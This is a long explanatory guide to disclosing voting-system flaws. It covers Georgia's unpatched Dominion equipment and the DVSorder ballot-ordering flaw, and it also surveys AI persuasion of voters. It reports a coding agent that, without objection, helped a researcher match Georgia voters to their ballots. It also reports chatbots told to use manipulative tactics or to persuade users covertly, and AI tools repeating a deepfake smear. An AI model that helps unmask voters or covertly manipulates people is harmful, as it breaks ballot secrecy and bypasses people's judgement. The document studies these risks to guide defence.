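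MITRE's conclusion may well hold for a county that controls access perfectly, but a fix also has to protect counties that don't. The two sides disagreed less about the software than about how well officials follow procedures. Even CISA's executive director said that states' standard procedures would detect an attack and in many cases prevent it. A finder who faces a commissioned rebuttal should therefore check what its authors tested and assumed, and look for evidence about those assumptions.

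By June 2023, Dominion, CISA, Georgia's secretary of state and the plaintiffs had all asked the court to release the report. The court released it on June 14 with a few technical details blacked out. Dominion's update, Democracy Suite 5.17, already had federal certification, but Halderman wrote only that it "purportedly" dealt with several of the flaws, because Dominion had not let him test it. In 2022 the EAC had found no breach of its guidelines, and it took no steps to decertify the old version, so states could still use it.

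### Georgia's uninstalled update

In 2023, Georgia decided to wait until after the 2024 presidential election to install the update statewide. It approved trials in several counties and planned to check that the software on each county's machines had not changed. Halderman objected that such a check could at best confirm that a machine was running the flawed version, and that malicious software could fake the result. He also thought announcing the delay gave attackers nearly 18 months to prepare.

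Georgia still had not installed the update after the election. AJC, the Atlanta newspaper, reported in August 2026 that the secretary of state's office had estimated that removing barcodes from ballots would cost $66 million, a change the office considered unnecessary. The office had also offered a simpler software patch for $15 million, mostly to pay technicians to visit tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners. The legislature funded neither. In 2026 it again provided no money, though this time the office had not asked for any. Lawmakers did not want to spend tens of millions of dollars on equipment they planned to replace, according to Groves (2026), in *State Election Board pressures secretary of state to update voting machines*.

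The missing update would also repair DVSorder, a flaw that can reveal the order in which ballots were cast. State officials had mostly dismissed it as too convoluted to exploit. That summer Max Springer, a Princeton researcher who had no part in discovering the flaw, gave a publicly available AI assistant the published research and public election records. He used it to work out, with high confidence, how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted in the May primaries. There is no sign that anyone else has done this, and Sterling maintained that it still involved a fair amount of guessing.

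In August the State Election Board, which makes election rules but does not run elections, rejected a proposal to require the update by mid-September. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports three objections from the secretary of state's lawyer: the secretary had not certified the update, installing it would take months, and there was no money for it. The first objection is weak because the secretary's own office had not acted, but the other two were sound by August.

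The board changed course in late September. Carolyn Roddy, who sponsored the new resolution, called it "irresponsible" to vote on machines with known vulnerabilities (95.5 WSB, *Georgia election board approves push for voting machine updates before midterms*, 2026). The resolution demanded the update, which the vendor had offered for free. It also demanded copies of the system's hard drives for the US Justice Department and other agencies (WSB-TV, *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines*, 2026). Less than two weeks before early voting, the board's director then asked federal officials to investigate the machines. A spokesman for the secretary of state accused the board of "trying to cause chaos at the 11th hour" (Groves, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*, 2026).

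The state and national Republican parties proposed that, as a stopgap, poll workers collect and shuffle the paper ballots before scanning them. Two Republicans on Georgia's election board criticised the idea, and it did not get enough support to pass (Thanawala, 2026, *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*).

Georgia instead restricted its data. It told counties to black out some records and refuse requests for others, and it worked with a vendor to scramble the order of ballot records before release. Halderman considered the scrambling necessary. Marilyn Marks, whose group campaigns for hand-marked ballots, argued that the state should stop recording the identifying information rather than hide it from the public. Restricting the data is a reasonable precaution for one election, but it comes too late for the May records and does not fix the flaws in the touchscreens.

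The next deadline may slip as well. Georgia lawmakers banned barcode counting from July 2026, but they found no replacement and moved the date to January 2028. They hope to have a new system in place for the presidential primary that spring. A committee will make recommendations in late January 2027, and buying the equipment would take four to six months after a law passes, according to *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028* (Groves, 2026). If the legislature does not agree on a replacement in 2027, Georgia could hold a second presidential election on software for which a fix has been available since 2023.

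### Liberty Vote before the 2026 midterms

Mojave said that Liberty Vote planned no changes before November 2026, while Liberty said it had never received Mojave's report. Both statements can be true. Manbir Gulati of Mojave told Defense One that the two companies had been in discussions, and a vendor can learn of a problem in conversation without seeing the evidence.

Liberty had a good excuse for not acting on a document that the government had not shared, but less excuse for not investigating further. Mojave had pointed to outdated commercial software in its public talk, and Liberty knows which commercial programs its systems contain. It could have compared their versions with the public lists of known flaws and told customers what it found, even though August was too late for most certified changes. The public record does not show whether it did.

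Mojave's executives said they had pressed for the report's publication for about a year and had heard that a freedom-of-information request might release it. A finder in their position should ask the agency in writing for permission to send the vendor a short list of outdated components. If the finder has no proof of delivery, the vendor can truthfully say that it never received a report.

### The case for leaving a flaw unfixed

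Officials and vendors who resist a repair often have good reasons, and a finder who dismisses those reasons will fail to persuade the people whose help is needed.

Vendors most often cite the cost of certification. Federal testing is slow, but the obstacle in Georgia was labour, since the EAC had certified the update and the software was free. The $15 million estimate is about 14% of the $107 million the state paid for the system in 2019. Declining to spend that on machines due for replacement within months is sensible, but Georgia has made the same calculation repeatedly while the replacement date moved. A finder can ask officials to divide the price by the number of elections the old system will have to serve if the replacement is late.

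The defence that physical safeguards make an attack impractical dates back to at least 2006. Princeton researchers demonstrated a vote-stealing program on a Diebold machine that year, and the company replied that every jurisdiction used security tape and numbered seals. A critic quoted the reply in Technology Liberation Front's *Diebold Blasts Felten Study* (2006) and pointed out that an insider could infect a machine in a minute, weeks or months before an election. Seals stop a casual intruder, and nobody has found evidence that an attacker used any of these flaws to change an American election. But in Coffee County, insiders let the intruders in. And when Halderman's students secretly altered one vote on every printed ballot in a mock election, only about 6% of voters reported it.

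Changing a voting system shortly before an election can do damage. Georgia introduced its present machines in 2020, and the June primary that year brought long lines and technical trouble, made worse by the pandemic and by training poll workers online. By Halderman's account, a faulty Dominion update had also created one of the ways to break into Georgia's touchscreens. In September 2026, the risk of a late change was the strongest reason to wait, since counties were already preparing their ballots. That reason was much weaker in spring 2023, twenty months before the presidential election, or in early 2025. Many other places that use the same equipment have installed the update, although none had to do it across a whole state.

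Some officials' greatest fear is that people alleging fraud will exploit any admission of a flaw, and events in Georgia justify that fear. After the majority on the State Election Board called for federal intervention over the 2020 election, FBI agents seized records from Fulton County. The board's only Democrat, Sara Tindall Ghazal, called the 2026 appeal a "bad-faith attempt" to prepare a challenge to results that Republicans might dislike. Leaving the flaw in place did not prevent any of this, and it let the board say truthfully that the state had known of the weakness for years and had not installed the fix. Officials can install an update and still refuse to hand over hard drives, and the best time to install it is when no election is near.

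### The order of escalation

A finder who meets resistance should take the following steps roughly in this order, and start several at once if time is short. The publication date stays fixed unless the finder has a specific reason to move it. Legislatures and courts usually take longer than any reasonable deadline, so the finder will often publish before they finish.

1. **Written record.** Ask the vendor which findings it disputes, for which versions and on what evidence, and ask for a date for the fix. Keep a one-page chronology with proof of delivery. Disclose any tie to a competitor now, before the vendor can reveal it.
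2. **Coordinator.** If two weeks pass without a substantive answer, ask CISA or CERT/CC to confirm the flaw independently. Georgia could call Halderman's findings exaggerated, but it could not easily say that CISA had imagined them. If the coordinator declines, move on the same day.
3. **Certifier.** The EAC said in 2022 that it would accept reports from researchers who could not reach a manufacturer, and that it would speed up the handling of patches for the ImageCast X. Ask whether the vendor has submitted a fix and whether the agency will withdraw approval of the old version once a new one is available. Put the same questions to state examiners, who may be able to order changes themselves, as California's secretary of state did in 2007.
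4. **Customers.** Write to the states and counties that use the product and to any that are about to buy it, since a vendor with a sale at stake has more reason to respond. Ask each office for an installation date and for its precautions until then.
5. **Legislature.** If money is the obstacle, give the budget committee a costed request before its session begins. Include the price of installation, the number of elections the old system must still serve and the experience of places that have already updated. A warning in August, as in Georgia, comes after most states have set their budgets.
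6. **Court.** A researcher rarely has grounds to sue over an unfixed flaw, but voters or candidates may, and they can call the researcher as an expert. Courts forced the Sequoia examination and the retirement of Georgia's Diebold machines. They are less dependable for getting repairs. In 2025 Judge Totenberg ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the Dominion system, nearly eight years after the lawsuit began.
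7. **Publication.** Name the flaw, the affected versions and the available precautions, and state who knew and when. If a fix exists but offices have not installed it, say so prominently, because voters and local reporters can then ask their own county for a date.

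## How much to publish, and in what words

Once the publication date is set, the finder has to decide what the announcement will contain. A county clerk needs to know which scanner has the flaw and what to do about it. An engineer who doubts the finding wants to see how the flaw works, and an attacker wants a program that exploits it. AI has made this choice harder because someone with no security training can now give a technical paper to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs until it reaches a goal, and get a working attack program back.

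### Levels of detail

| What the finder publishes | Who gains most | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a flaw, with the vendor's name and the deadline | Customers, who can press the vendor | A reason to examine the product |
| A warning with the affected versions, the harm and the precautions | Election offices and voters | A fair idea of where to look |
| The mechanism | Independent experts, and vendors with similar designs | The discovery, without the work |
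| A test tool | Offices unsure whether they have the flaw | A way to choose targets |
| A repair tool | Offices that cannot wait for the vendor | The location of the flaw, if the tool shows what it changes |
| A working attack | Finders facing a vendor that denies the flaw | Nearly everything |

A warning can reveal more than its writer intends. In October 2022 the EAC sent officials a notice about DVSorder, a flaw that exposes the order in which people cast their ballots. The EAC left out the mechanism but said the problem lay in how the scanners named their ballot images, which could have given a capable researcher a place to start.

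Crimmins and colleagues published nearly every level on one day, six days after that notice. On their website, they explained the mechanism, posted a short program that reproduced the scanners' numbering, and offered free tools for testing and cleaning ballot records. The test tool showed what fraction of the ballots in a file were exposed. Clerks could use it to check a file before releasing it, but anyone else could use it to find counties that had already released a vulnerable file.

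### Springer's study of the Georgia primary

Nearly four years later, on August 3, 2026, *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* described how Max Springer gave a coding agent the DVSorder paper and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. Springer, a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton with a doctorate in applied mathematics, was not a security researcher and had never been to Georgia. He paid $20 for access to the agent, touched no voting machine and used only public records. Within a couple of hours he had a working process for the May 2026 primary, and the agent, which never refused or raised a concern, had listed the further records it would need to identify individual voters.

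Springer examined 139 counties. In 114 of them, the agent could recover the order in which people cast their in-person ballots. This covered 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9% of those cast in person in these counties. A ballot's place in the order does not include the voter's name, so this figure is not a count of people whose votes Springer learned.

He could match some ballots to named voters using only the public ballot records and early-voting lists. If only one person from a party voted early in a precinct on a certain day with a certain type of ballot, only one ballot could be theirs. This was true of about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed.

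Springer obtained more public records for two places, including the order in which voters had checked in. Heard County, one of Georgia's smallest, had 650 early in-person voters. The agent matched most of them to a single ballot and narrowed the others to two possible ballots each. He reports the same result for 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting site in Cherokee County. Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*, put the number identified "with fair certainty" at more than 2,200, nearly nine in ten of the voters at the two places.

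Springer's post opens with the stronger claim that in some counties he can determine the exact ballot of every voter at the voting sites. His results fall somewhat short of that, because the agent could not always choose between two ballots.

The task was also easier than it sounds because the DVSorder paper contains a working program for the scanners' numbering. The agent did not have to derive the method from a description. It mainly had to adapt the method to Georgia's files and combine those with other records. Springer estimates that a trained programmer used to need weeks or months to turn a paper like this into working code, which seems high when the paper already includes part of the code.

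### Whether the matches are correct

A reader who commented on Springer's post objected that Springer could not know whether his matches were right. People do not scan their ballots in the order they check in, because some take longer to vote. If one voter checks in and leaves without scanning a ballot, every later match could be off by one. The reader argued that the only way to test the matches would be to expose real voters, who could deny the result. *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability* (Lutz, 2022) had pointed out when the flaw first became public that linking a voter to a ballot also requires the exact order in which people scanned.

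This is a good objection to the results from Heard County and Ball Ground. Springer gives no error rate for them, and an agent's confidence in a match does not prove it. But the objection does not affect the recovered ballot order, which does not depend on check-in records. It also does not affect the 1% of voters with only one possible ballot, as long as the public records are accurate.

Researchers can test a match without exposing an unwilling voter if a voter volunteers. *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026) describes such a test. Alexander Glover, a law student at the University of Georgia, gave written consent, and three days before the November election a stranger correctly read out every choice on his May primary ballot. This one success does not give an error rate, since Glover does not say how many other voters the stranger tried. But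 a person would rarely guess a whole primary ballot by luck, so the case is good evidence that at least some matches are right.

Jeanne Dufort, who chairs a county Democratic committee and has no technical training, says she has repeated the work. She used AI and public records to match voters in one rural county to their primary ballots in a few hours, according to Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026). She is a plaintiff in that lawsuit and so has an interest in the result, but her case helps answer the objection that a mathematician is hardly a typical member of the public.

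### Georgia's reply

Gabriel Sterling, of the secretary of state's office, was partly right about the guesswork, at least for the matches that depend on check-in order. He also told Groves that new instructions the office had sent to counties in July should make matching impossible. But those instructions apply to later releases of data and don't protect people who voted in May.

Sterling also doubted that anyone would bother, telling Brumback that a person who wanted to buy or coerce votes would find mail ballots easier, and that campaigns could more cheaply contact voters who fit a profile. That may be true of large schemes, but a suspicious employer or spouse wants to know how one person voted. Sara Tindall Ghazal of the State Election Board pointed out that revealing how someone voted is a felony. The law may deter people from publishing votes, but it does less to deter someone who quietly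 acts on what they learn, because officials cannot detect that anyone has analysed a public file.

The instructions also do not cover everyone who holds the records. Dufort and two other plaintiffs sued on November 13 to stop VotingWorks, a group that helps Georgia audit its elections, from accepting files traceable to voters. VotingWorks says it strips an identifying number before the files reach its server. The plaintiffs reply that removing the number alone often leaves the records traceable.

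Although individual matches are disputed, Springer's study shows that exploiting this flaw now takes only $20 and an afternoon. The complexity that Georgia officials cited is therefore no longer a sound reason to leave the flaw in place. Doubt about a match also does little to protect the voter. An employer who is fairly sure how an employee voted may act on it, and if the match is wrong, the employee suffers for a vote they didn't cast.

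### Whether to publish less

Springer concludes that officials must patch faster and that researchers must reconsider how they disclose flaws. Researchers could, for example, publish less. When Crimmins and colleagues published in 2022, a reader needed some skill to use their findings. The paper stayed available, Georgia kept the same scanners, and AI models improved until the skill hardly mattered. Since a finder cannot withdraw a published method, they should consider who will be able to use it by the time officials replace the equipment, perhaps ten years later. Springer's experience also suggests that finders should not count on AI companies' safeguards to stop misuse.

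But secrecy is becoming less effective for the same reason. Crimmins and colleagues discovered DVSorder from public information. In 2022, several of them independently worked out the whole numbering scheme from a short list of ballot numbers within a few days, without the agents Springer used. An agent could probably do the same today from a vague warning. Withholding the mechanism might have delayed attackers only briefly.

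Withholding the method would also have had drawbacks. Dominion's notice wrongly suggested that the flaw affected only one series of its software, and outsiders could show otherwise because they had the method. San Francisco's Elections Commission used the published details to confirm the flaw in the city's own data. Other vendors could check their products for the same mistake, which researchers have found repeatedly in voting systems since 2004.

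How much to hold back therefore depends on what an attacker would still lack after reading the warning. With DVSorder, an attacker lacked almost nothing, since the data was public and the numbering was weak. Hiding the method would delay an attack very little, and officials do better to clean the data. If an attack requires the vendor's private software and an open scanner, an outsider's AI agent lacks much of what it needs, and withholding the mechanism could protect voters for months. It would protect Dominion's customers less than most, because copies of the Dominion software used in Georgia have circulated since the Coffee County breach.

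Working attack code is the easiest part to leave out. A finder can demonstrate the attack privately to a coordinator or a neutral laboratory, and officials rarely need the code to protect themselves. The DVSorder team could probably have left its short program off the website in October 2022 without hurting any county, because clerks did not need to understand the numbering to use the cleaning tool. Leaving it off would have delayed a skilled attacker by a few days at most, but it might have stopped a curious amateur in the weeks after the midterms. Springer handled this well. His post names no voter and includes no code of his own, and readers can still judge the scale of the problem from his totals.

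### Repair tools first, details later

A finder can also publish in stages. The first announcement describes the harm, the affected versions and the precautions, and includes a repair tool if possible. The finder explains how the weakness works once election offices have had time to act, or on a final date announced in advance, and publishes exploit code last, if at all.

Halderman and Springall's 96-page report on Georgia's touchscreens followed roughly this course, though a court controlled the timing. CISA published its summary and precautions a year before the full report came out. A delay helps only where officials use it, and Georgia did not patch its machines during that year. The finder can ask each state what it will do with the delay, and shorten it if the answer is nothing.

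Mojave's talk at DEF CON had a different weakness, because the public got the conclusions without the report behind them. When finders delay publishing the evidence, they should let an independent reviewer examine it in the meantime and publicly name that reviewer. Otherwise, people have to take the warning on trust, and a vendor can call it exaggerated.

Releasing a repair tool requires as much care as disclosing the attack it prevents. The DVSorder cleaning tool replaced each ballot's number with a new one, the same in every file, so people could still compare a scanned ballot with its electronic record. Crimmins and colleagues gave the new numbers a visibly different format so that staff would not release an uncleaned file by accident. They told offices to run the tool on a copy of the data, away from the computers that produce official results, and published its source code so suspicious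 citizens could check that it did not alter votes.

In 2022 the website's simplest advice to clerks who published spreadsheets was to protect voters by deleting one column. But according to the 2024 paper, deleting identifying numbers is not reliable unless the office also shuffles the records, so a clerk who followed the original advice exactly might still have exposed voters. Finders should ask a colleague to attack the repaired data before they recommend a repair. They should also put a date and version number on their instructions so that offices can tell when the advice has changed.

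### Proving priority with a hash

Researchers sometimes publish early to get credit before somebody else announces the same flaw. A hash commitment removes much of that pressure. The finder writes a full description of the flaw, publishes only its hash (a short string computed from the text), and releases the description later. Until then, the hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw.

In the list of hashes that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its models' findings, the text behind each hash includes the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a second hash of the demonstration program. The public learns about the finding in three steps:

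1. Before Anthropic has told the maintainer, it publishes only the hash and the date.
2. After the report goes out, it adds the finding's status, severity and discovery date.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, and usually releases the text so that readers can check it.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the list, even if it later withdraws the finding. Election researchers should copy this rule. Without it, a finder could publish hashes of twenty guesses, reveal the one that turned out to be right and delete the rest.

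A hash can leak a short or predictable text, such as "The scanner's password is the county's name", because someone can guess the text, compute its hash and compare. The finder should add a long random string to the text before computing the hash, and keep a copy of the text and the string. A state official or a lawyer could be the independent person who records the date.

Before an election, the finder should publish the hash without comment or not at all. A researcher who posts a hash in October and announces that it hides a flaw in a voting machine starts a rumour that nobody can check. The finder can avoid this by sending the hash privately to the vendor and the state.

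The same technique could settle the argument over Springer's matches. A researcher would recruit volunteers who consent in writing, predict each one's ballot and give the hashed predictions to a neutral party. The volunteers would then write down how they voted, and the neutral party would count how many predictions were right and wrong. The random string is essential because a ballot has a limited number of likely combinations. The researcher should first ask a lawyer whether the voter's consent is enough under Georgia's felony law.

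### How the public reacted to DVSorder

To avoid feeding conspiracy theories about Dominion, Crimmins and colleagues asked a range of experts to read their website before it went public. The website called DVSorder a "privacy flaw" throughout and stressed that the flaw could not change votes. In their 2024 paper, they judged the strategy a success. They wrote that the University of Washington analysis showed that conspiracy theories gained little traction and that nearly every widely shared post kept the "privacy flaw" wording.

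*Election Vulnerability Disclosure Becomes Fodder for Dueling Conspiratorial Narratives on Telegram* reports more mixed findings. Caulfield, Kharazian and colleagues at Washington and Stanford followed news of the flaw for two weeks. The news spread little on Twitter, where the discussion stayed largely factual but was mainly among people who already distrusted the machines. Within half an hour of the announcement, the editor of a right-wing news site posted a link to an article about the flaw. His post did not mention that the flaw left results unaffected, which appeared only further down in the article.

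The same editor's post on Telegram received more than 250,000 views, and users there speculated more freely. Some took the flaw as proof that attackers could change results. Others decided that the researchers were using the flaw to help Democrats hide evidence of fraud, by giving officials an excuse to withhold ballot records. A post making that argument appeared within about three hours. It drew on the website's advice that officials could "sanitize" their data, an ordinary technical term for removing sensitive details that sounded like destroying evidence to people who were collecting ballot records to prove fraud.

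The analysis cannot show how much the wording helped, because it covers only a sample of Telegram posts and nobody tested the announcement against a differently worded one. It does suggest two easy improvements. The headline and first sentence should state the limit on the harm, because people who share a link will see them. The finder should also show the draft to someone outside computer security, who is more likely to notice that readers could misunderstand a word like "sanitize". "Remove the numbers that could identify voters" is longer but hard to misread.

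### "Vulnerability" and other words

The EAC later added a preface to its DVSorder notice to clarify the word "vulnerability". It said it had used the term as the US standards agency NIST defines it, to mean a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that somebody could exploit or trigger. The preface, which Crimmins and colleagues reproduce, described the issue as a potential privacy risk.

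The explanation was accurate, but it came too late for people who had already read the first version and had no reason to return to it. Officials and vendors use the word in their own procedures, so finders don't need to avoid it. They can explain it the first time it appears or, in a notice for the public, write "flaw" and immediately say what the flaw could do.

An announcement should state separately what an attacker could do, whether anyone has done it, and how anyone would know. Writers often address the second point with "there is no evidence of exploitation", which is useful only if someone has looked and an attack would leave traces. For DVSorder in 2022, that sentence would have been true but nearly useless, because an attacker only had to download a file. If officials have compared the software on forty scanners with the certified version and found no changes, the announcement should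 say so and include the number of scanners.

Figures need the same care. The Coalition for Good Governance explains that 1.5 million is the number of ballots Springer could put in order, and it reports the matching of voters separately. Saying that AI exposed 1.5 million votes conflates the two.

The finder should also leave out guesses about motive. One commenter on Springer's post took the scanners' weak numbering as a sign that Dominion had deliberately kept a way to reverse it. Another, David Jefferson, replied that there was no evidence for this and that a programmer who knew little about security could easily have made the mistake. Accusing the vendor of acting deliberately risks a defamation suit and draws attention away from the repair.

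### A model advisory

The following notice is about the hypothetical scanner flaw reported in July 2028, which someone could exploit by opening a cover and reaching a port. The finder publishes the notice on August 4, three months before the presidential election, and leaves out the technical details.

> **Example 200 ballot scanners need a seal on the side cover before the November election**
>
> A flaw in the Example 200 could let someone who opens its side cover change how it counts ballots. The flaw does not let anyone change the paper ballots, and nobody can use it over the internet. It affects software versions 4.0 to 4.3. The researchers have not tested other models. There is no sign that anyone has used this flaw in an election. In July, two counties compared the software on 40 scanners with the certified version and found no changes, but nobody has yet checked the other scanners.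 Election offices should put a numbered seal on the side cover and have two people present whenever anyone opens it. Poll workers should compare the seal with the log when polls open and close. If a seal is broken, they should set the scanner aside, call the state election office and count its ballots by hand. Voters can use these scanners. They can ask their county whether it has sealed the covers and how many paper ballots it will check by hand after the election. The vendor is working on a fix but does not expect approval before November 7. The researchers reported the flaw to the vendor on July 5 and have shown the full evidence to the state's voting-system examiner. They will publish the technical details after counties install the fix, and no later than June 1, 2029.

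The notice identifies the cover so that poll workers can seal it, even though an attacker could also learn which cover to open. It leaves out what is behind the cover and how the software accepts a replacement, because poll workers do not need to know either. Before publishing, the finder should send the text to the vendor and the state and ask them to correct errors by a fixed date. They may suggest better precautions, but they should not be allowed to remove the sentence about the scanners that nobody has checked.

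## AI that can manipulate voters, and why nobody can patch it

Someone who finds a flaw in a ballot scanner can ask the vendor to fix it and ask officials to seal the cover in the meantime. If someone shows that an AI model can mislead voters, there may be no company that can remove the problem, because rival models can do the same thing and part of the weakness lies in how people decide what to believe. The seriousness of the problem is also harder to judge. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot has shifted opinions substantially, but there is no good evidence yet that AI has decided an election.

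### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

Campaigns exist to change people's minds, so a chatbot that does the same is not necessarily doing anything wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to reject them. Manipulation deliberately gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

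The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that manipulation always causes "process harm", even when it fails, because it bypasses the person's judgement. It causes "outcome harm" only if the person comes to believe or do something against their own interests. A voter who hears a lie about a candidate and ignores it has suffered only process harm.

The legal limits are different. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Much misleading campaign speech is legal in the United States, though many states punish people who lie to voters about when or how to vote. A finder who reports "manipulation" should therefore say which meaning they intend.

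Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model, while others read cards about it. The model had a hidden goal, and in some conversations it was also told to use manipulative tactics. It used them when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked. A transcript full of manipulative tactics is therefore evidence of process harm, but it does not show that the tactics would sway voters.

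### What AI can do to voters

Four capabilities matter most in an election. A model can answer each voter's own objections in conversation. It can imitate a candidate, an official or a supposed witness in text, sound or video. It can write for many fake accounts that seem to belong to different people. And it can give false information about when, where or how to vote, either by mistake or because somebody wants it to.

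Impersonation was common in the 2026 midterms. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

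People using false identities can also get fabricated stories into real newspapers. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 such stories for small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

Wrong answers about voting are often accidental. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots and AI search summaries were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on most questions about who can vote and when, where and how to do it. They did consistently worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Even a low error rate matters, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

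### Persuasion in experiments

Most of the research is on conversations with chatbots. *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of these in December 2025. For the *Nature* paper, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

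The chatbots moved people by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support, and about a third of that remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the two papers, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though this is not quite the same measure. People who opposed a candidate moved most. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The largest shift, of at least ten points, was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). Many of them probably had no firm opinion beforehand.

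In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the information the model had about the person added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So there is little evidence so far to support the fear that AI will win votes by tailoring its arguments to each voter.

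In the same experiments, the settings that made models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive setting combined would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its checkable claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims.

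Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

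AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its effect on attitudes also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

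These are mostly experiments on open persuasion, so a large shift in participants' views does not by itself show manipulation. But they do show how easily persuasion can become manipulation, because participants were almost no more likely to think their AI partner had lied when more of its claims were false. An operator who wanted to deceive voters could therefore expect few of them to notice.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

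Paid volunteers in an experiment have to discuss politics, but most people use chatbots for other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

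Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The hidden version did poorly partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject raised, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Users who did see it also changed their views little, because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

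Timing may explain some of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while users may have seen a hidden remark weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations gave the AI a chance to make such a remark in the last day, the effect was nearly three times the overall figure, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

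Users also rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. A determined company could still do more than these researchers, who gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the effect on a presidential vote would probably be even smaller.

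The experiment is the best available evidence against the idea that a popular chatbot could quietly swing an election. It does not rule out smaller effects, which could matter in a close race.

### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

The experiments measured opinions, voting intentions and donations, not actual votes. To learn whether AI changed an election result, researchers would need to know who saw which AI-generated content or talked to which chatbot, and how those people would otherwise have voted.

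AI was common in campaign advertising. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought this was an undercount. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the content.

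The Republicans then lost heavily. Talarico, one of the candidates most often faked, won his race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. That conclusion is reasonable, but the election results cannot prove it, because without the ads the Republicans might have lost by more, including to Talarico. Even if the ads did fail, that is little evidence about chatbots, which can answer a voter's objections as an ad cannot.

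Chatbots had little chance to manipulate voters because few voters asked them about the election. In late September, only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI summaries in search results probably reached more people. In a survey by political consultants, about two in five voters said they had received election details from one.

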